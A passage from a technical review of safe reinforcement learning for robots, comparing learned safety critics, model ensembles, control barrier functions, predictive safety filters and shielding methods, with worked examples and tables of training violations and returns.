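Suppose the budget is 30 and the episode has already used 22, leaving 8. If the estimate is 6 for the guide's action and 5 for the online policy's, the guide acts if the designer tolerates a difference of at least 1. If the estimate for the guide's action is 10 instead, the online policy acts. If both estimates exceed 8, the algorithm takes the action with the lower estimate. The guide's share of each episode shrinks during training and reaches zero after 40,000 iterations.

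The logged data trains only the guide. The cost estimator starts from scratch and learns from online experience, so it is least reliable when the online policy is also worst. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting harm. In the undiscounted case, if each estimate is within ε of the truth, the designer tolerates a difference of ζ, and the guide may act for at most H steps, then the guide adds at most (ζ + 2ε)H/2 to the online policy's expected overrun. With H at 100, ζ at 0 and ε at 0.5, the bound is 50, which is more than the whole budget.

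### Models that track their own uncertainty

A third approach is to learn a model of the robot's motion and let the failures happen inside the model. The model is wrong in places, so the method also needs a way to identify where the model's predictions are unreliable.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) keeps a set of models that all fit the data. It allows a policy only if the expected cost is within budget under the most pessimistic model. If the budget is 25 and five models predict costs of 12, 15, 14, 28 and 13, the method rejects the policy because one prediction exceeds the budget, even though the average is 16.4. During an exploration phase, it picks the allowed policies on which the models are most uncertain. The new data makes the models' predictions more similar, which can bring more policies within the budget.

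The safety proof shows that, with high probability, every policy used during learning has an expected cost within budget. It assumes that the method starts with at least one safe policy, that the robot's dynamics are smooth in a specific mathematical sense, and that the true dynamics lie within the models' stated uncertainty. The version for camera images replaces the statistical model in the proof with an ensemble of neural networks. Agreement among these networks is weaker evidence that their predictions are right, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

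In Dyna-SAuR, Eisele and colleagues train a safety filter in simulation, using an ensemble of seven networks as the model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the robot is safe and the model's uncertainty is low enough. If either condition fails, the simulated episode ends with a penalty of 100, so the filter learns to treat states where the model is too uncertain as dangerous. The robot then collects real data with the filter in place, which improves the model, and the next filter can be less restrictive.

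The filter's output divides actions into allowed and forbidden ones. For a cart balancing a pole, the only action is a force between −1 and 1. An output of 0.75 allows forces of at least 0.5, while an output of −0.25 allows forces of at most 0.5. The training objective includes a small penalty on the size of the output, which discourages needless restrictions. Without this penalty, the filter was still safe but the policy had a lower return.

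This design also addresses the shortage of dangerous examples. On the cart task, 30% of the simulated episodes start from states 10 to 50 steps before an earlier simulated failure. When Eisele and colleagues removed their special starting states, failures in the real task increased.

### Violations during training

| Method and task | Prior data or knowledge | Result during later training |
|---|---|---|
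| Yu and colleagues, four robot-hand tasks | Logged data for the guide | Average cost near the limit of 30 |
| As and colleagues, pendulum and cart | Theory assumes a known safe policy | No cost in ten episodes |
| As and colleagues, camera-guided navigation | 200,000 steps with no safety penalty | Fewer violations than three other methods |
| Eisele and colleagues, cart | 30,000 steps with no safety limits | At most one failure per training run |
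| Eisele and colleagues, Walker | 4,000,000 steps with no safety limits | At least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods |

The results aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ and define violations differently. A cost near 30 is a success for a method with a budget of 30, but it would be a serious failure on the cart task, where a single fall counts as a violation.

As with pretrained safety critics, these counts leave out harm done while collecting the prior data. For Walker, that data is 4 million steps, 100 times what Dyna-SAuR collects in each round of training. Eisele and colleagues generated it with a partly trained walking policy plus random disturbances, and note that logs from any other controller could replace it.

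On the pendulum and the cart, As and colleagues also tested a version that planned with the average model instead of the most pessimistic one. It violated the constraints during learning, which is good evidence that the pessimism mattered. The pessimistic version ended with a lower return.

Eisele and colleagues checked their model's accuracy on two slices of the cart's state space. Wherever the ensemble was certain, the error in predicting the next state was below 0.01. But Walker has 17 state variables, compared with the cart's four. Walker's return levelled off, and they suggest that the region where the ensemble is certain is hard to expand in so many dimensions.

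### Control barrier functions

Control theorists object that a learned safety network does not guarantee safety. If a safety critic is wrong on only 0.1% of steps and its errors are independent, about 63% of 1,000-step episodes will include at least one error. Control theorists instead look for a proof of safety that covers every state in a defined region.

A *control barrier function* is the best-known tool for this. It assigns each state a safety margin, m, which is zero or more in the safe region. (The sign is the opposite of the harm h used earlier.) As Guerrier and colleagues explain, the filter requires the margin to satisfy

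dm/dt ≥ −km

where k is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it nears zero, so it never becomes negative. When the policy proposes an action that breaks this condition, the filter substitutes the nearest one that satisfies it, as in the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. For many robots the condition is linear in the action, and a computer can then find the answer in real time.

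With a barrier function, however, the designer must first show that some available action satisfies the condition in every state of the safe region.

For the earlier car driving towards a wall at position 1, a valid margin is the safety value with its sign reversed:

m = 1 − x − v²/2

With acceleration a, this margin changes at a rate of −v(1 + a). If k is 1, the filter requires a ≤ m/v − 1. At position 0 and speed 0.5, the margin is 0.875, so the filter allows accelerations up to 0.75. At position 0.5 and speed 0.9, the margin is 0.095, so the car has to brake at 0.89 or harder. The proof works because full braking is still enough when the margin is zero.

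The distance to the wall, 1 − x, wouldn't work as a margin because its rate of change, −v, doesn't depend on the acceleration. The designer had to know the formula for stopping distance, and no such formula exists for a walking robot. Guerrier and colleagues list this difficulty and the need for a model of the system among the main limitations of the approach.

The proof is also only as accurate as the model. If the real brakes are 10% weaker, a car at position 0.5 and speed 1 needs a distance of 0.56 to stop instead of 0.5. The filter still classifies the state as safe, so the car hits the wall at a speed of about 0.32.

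### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter replaces the formula for the margin with a search. Before each action, it searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. The sequence must keep the robot within its limits for a fixed number of steps and end in a small region where a simple controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The robot takes only the first action, and then the filter searches again.

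If the robot has a safe plan now, it also has one at the next step, since it can follow the rest of the old plan and then use the simple controller. This argument requires a model of the robot, a limit on the model's error, and a proof that the simple controller works in its region despite that error.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested a safety filter that planned 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead on a simulated quadrotor. They measured the model's error by taking random actions from random states, and the largest error was 0.0205. They also softened the constraints so that the search would always return an answer, which is why 0.22% of training steps still violated a constraint.

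The experiment with a real quadrotor used a simpler, linear model, whose largest error was 0.1267. Many of the large errors were considered outliers, and the filter was designed for errors up to 0.0515, the average plus three standard deviations. This choice was practical, but it means the proof didn't cover every measured error.

### Training with the filter or adding it later

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested whether a policy should learn with the filter in place. Their full method filters every training action, starts episodes only from states where the filter can find a safe plan, and penalizes the squared size of each correction. The baselines are the policies described earlier, which trained without a filter. The table gives the simulated quadrotor's return with and without the filter after training, out of a maximum of 250.

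| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |

No final policy violated a constraint with the filter in place, but all of them did without it, including those trained with a filter. The two policies trained with small correction penalties also lost most of their return when the filter was removed, so they had come to depend on it to fly. A penalty of 10 prevented this loss, but the policy still violated constraints without the filter.

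Training with the filter improved the final return only modestly. The best policy trained with the filter scored 214, and the best baseline scored 210 once it had a filter, but each result had a spread of about 14, well above the difference. On the real quadrotor, the corresponding returns were 316 and 312 out of 375. The clearer advantages were fewer violations during training and faster learning. Policies trained with the filter passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, but each simulated step took about five times as long to compute, so training in a simulator would have taken roughly twice as long. The smaller number of steps is likely to matter more on a real robot, where each step carries a risk.

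### A learned network inside a proof

Yun and colleagues' method, PS2-RL, combines a learned network with a safety proof that doesn't depend on the network being right. It starts with a small region around a steady state, such as level flight, where a simple controller is provably safe. A network then learns a backup policy that brings the robot into this region quickly without breaking a limit. In training, the policy scores βᴺ if the robot arrives safely after N steps, where β is just below 1, and zero if it fails.

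Before each action, the method uses the robot's equations of motion to simulate the backup policy over a fixed period. The states from which the backup policy arrives safely form the certified region. A projection layer then changes the task policy's action as little as possible to keep the robot inside that region. As with the rollout-based filter on the car robot, a poor backup policy limits what the robot can do but does not make it unsafe.

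The theorem states that any task policy is safe behind this layer, even an untrained one. It assumes that the equations of motion are exact, deterministic, and linear in the action, and that the robot starts in the certified region. In practice, the method checks the simulated escape at a finite number of moments, so the proof holds only if those checks are also frequent enough.

Learning the backup policy made a large difference on the two tracking tasks described earlier. Both versions below were safe in all 10,000 test episodes.

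| Backup policy | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: relevant states it can recover from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand | 0.97 m | 1.34 m | 60% |
| Learned | 0.53 m | 0.59 m | 84% |

Near the 3-metre ceiling, the share of recoverable states rose from 36% to 69%. A method based on an ordinary barrier function was also completely safe, but its position error on the quadrotor was 3.71 metres. The method's barrier condition could adjust only the thrust, because rotation affects altitude less directly.

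When Yun and colleagues then removed the projection layer from the trained quadrotor policy, none of its episodes were safe. Adding the layer only after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41 to 45% worse, a much larger decline than Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since the path in the earlier quadrotor task extended only slightly beyond the position limits, while the path in Yun and colleagues' task peaks half a metre above the ceiling.

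### When the model has to be learned too

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does not assume that the equations of motion are known. It models the robot's motion with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of error, which widens farther from the data. The shield uses this model to predict the states the robot could reach by taking the proposed action and then following a backup controller. It accepts the action only if the whole range of likely states stays within the limits and ends inside a known safe region. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

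An episode's total risk is at most the sum of the risks accepted at each step, so a 1,000-step episode with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step has at least a 90% chance of being safe. Checking such a small risk by random simulation would be slow. Goodall and Belardinelli quote a formula that would require about 46,000 simulations before every action for 99% confidence. Their shield instead calculates the range of likely states directly.

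The safety guarantee depends on the model's margins of error being correct. Early in training they weren't, and the shielded policy had some violations until the model had enough data. By the end of training, it was safe in every test on all ten tasks, over five runs each. Constrained policy optimization was fully safe on only two of the ten tasks, although it often had a higher return. On a version of the cart task that rewards movement, constrained policy optimization returned 152 and was safe 98% of the time, while the shielded policy returned 31.

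The method also assumes that the designer already has the backup controller and its safe region. The result on Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 state variables, shows how much this matters. The robot stayed safe throughout and earned the full bonus for staying healthy, but the shield overrode the learned policy at every step.

### The case for an imperfect filter

Supporters of learned networks reply that the assumptions behind these proofs seldom hold for the robots that most need a filter. Eisele and colleagues argue that classical filters require extensive knowledge of the system and work poorly in high dimensions. The proofs above also rely on fairly smooth dynamics, but Walker's motion changes abruptly when its feet strike the ground. Yun and colleagues have tested their method on systems with at most ten state variables, and have not tested it on hardware.

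Computing power may be less of an obstacle than modelling the robot. In PS2-RL, doubling the number of state variables makes the most computationally demanding part of the safety calculation take about eight times as long, whereas in a grid-based method it squares the number of cells. When the researchers added two walls to the quadrotor task, the number of safety conditions rose from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds. Yun and colleagues suggest that a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how its outputs change with its inputs, could replace hand-written equations. The proof would then apply to the simulator, and whether it also applied to the robot would depend on how well the two match.

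An imperfect filter can still be useful. If a robot would otherwise fall 500 times while learning, a filter that prevents 99% of them leaves five falls. That may make an otherwise impossible experiment affordable when each fall breaks a cheap part, but it isn't enough if one fall could injure somebody.

Yun and colleagues consider formal guarantees generally impossible without knowledge of the dynamics, and As and colleagues likewise call safety without any prior knowledge unrealistic. They disagree about whether that knowledge should consist of equations or of data and known safe policies.

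### What would decide between them

Neither Yun and colleagues nor Eisele and colleagues compare their method with the other kind. The cart-pole benchmark would be a good first test for such a comparison, since its equations are known and learned filters already work on it.

- **Model error near the limits.** A proof applies only if the real error stays within the assumed bound, including with worn parts or an unusual load. Even if 1,000 representative measurements all fall within the bound, the true rate of larger errors could be about 0.3%, or one every seven seconds at 50 decisions per second.
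- **Freedom left to the policy.** A filter that overrides every action, as on Hopper, provides safety without a useful learned policy. The share of task-relevant states from which the backup policy can recover is a good early indication.
- **Failures in states the network calls safe.** Ordinary test episodes rarely reach the edge of the safe region. A better test would start the robot there, in a protective rig or an independent simulator, and count how often the escape fails.
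- **All violations, at a similar return.** The count should include those that occurred while collecting data and calibrating the model.

The proof is useful if the error bound holds and the backup policy covers the states the task needs, because it then covers situations that were never tested. If the bound has to be so wide that the filter blocks the task, a learned filter may be the only useful option, and its measured failure rate has to be low enough given the harm a failure could cause.
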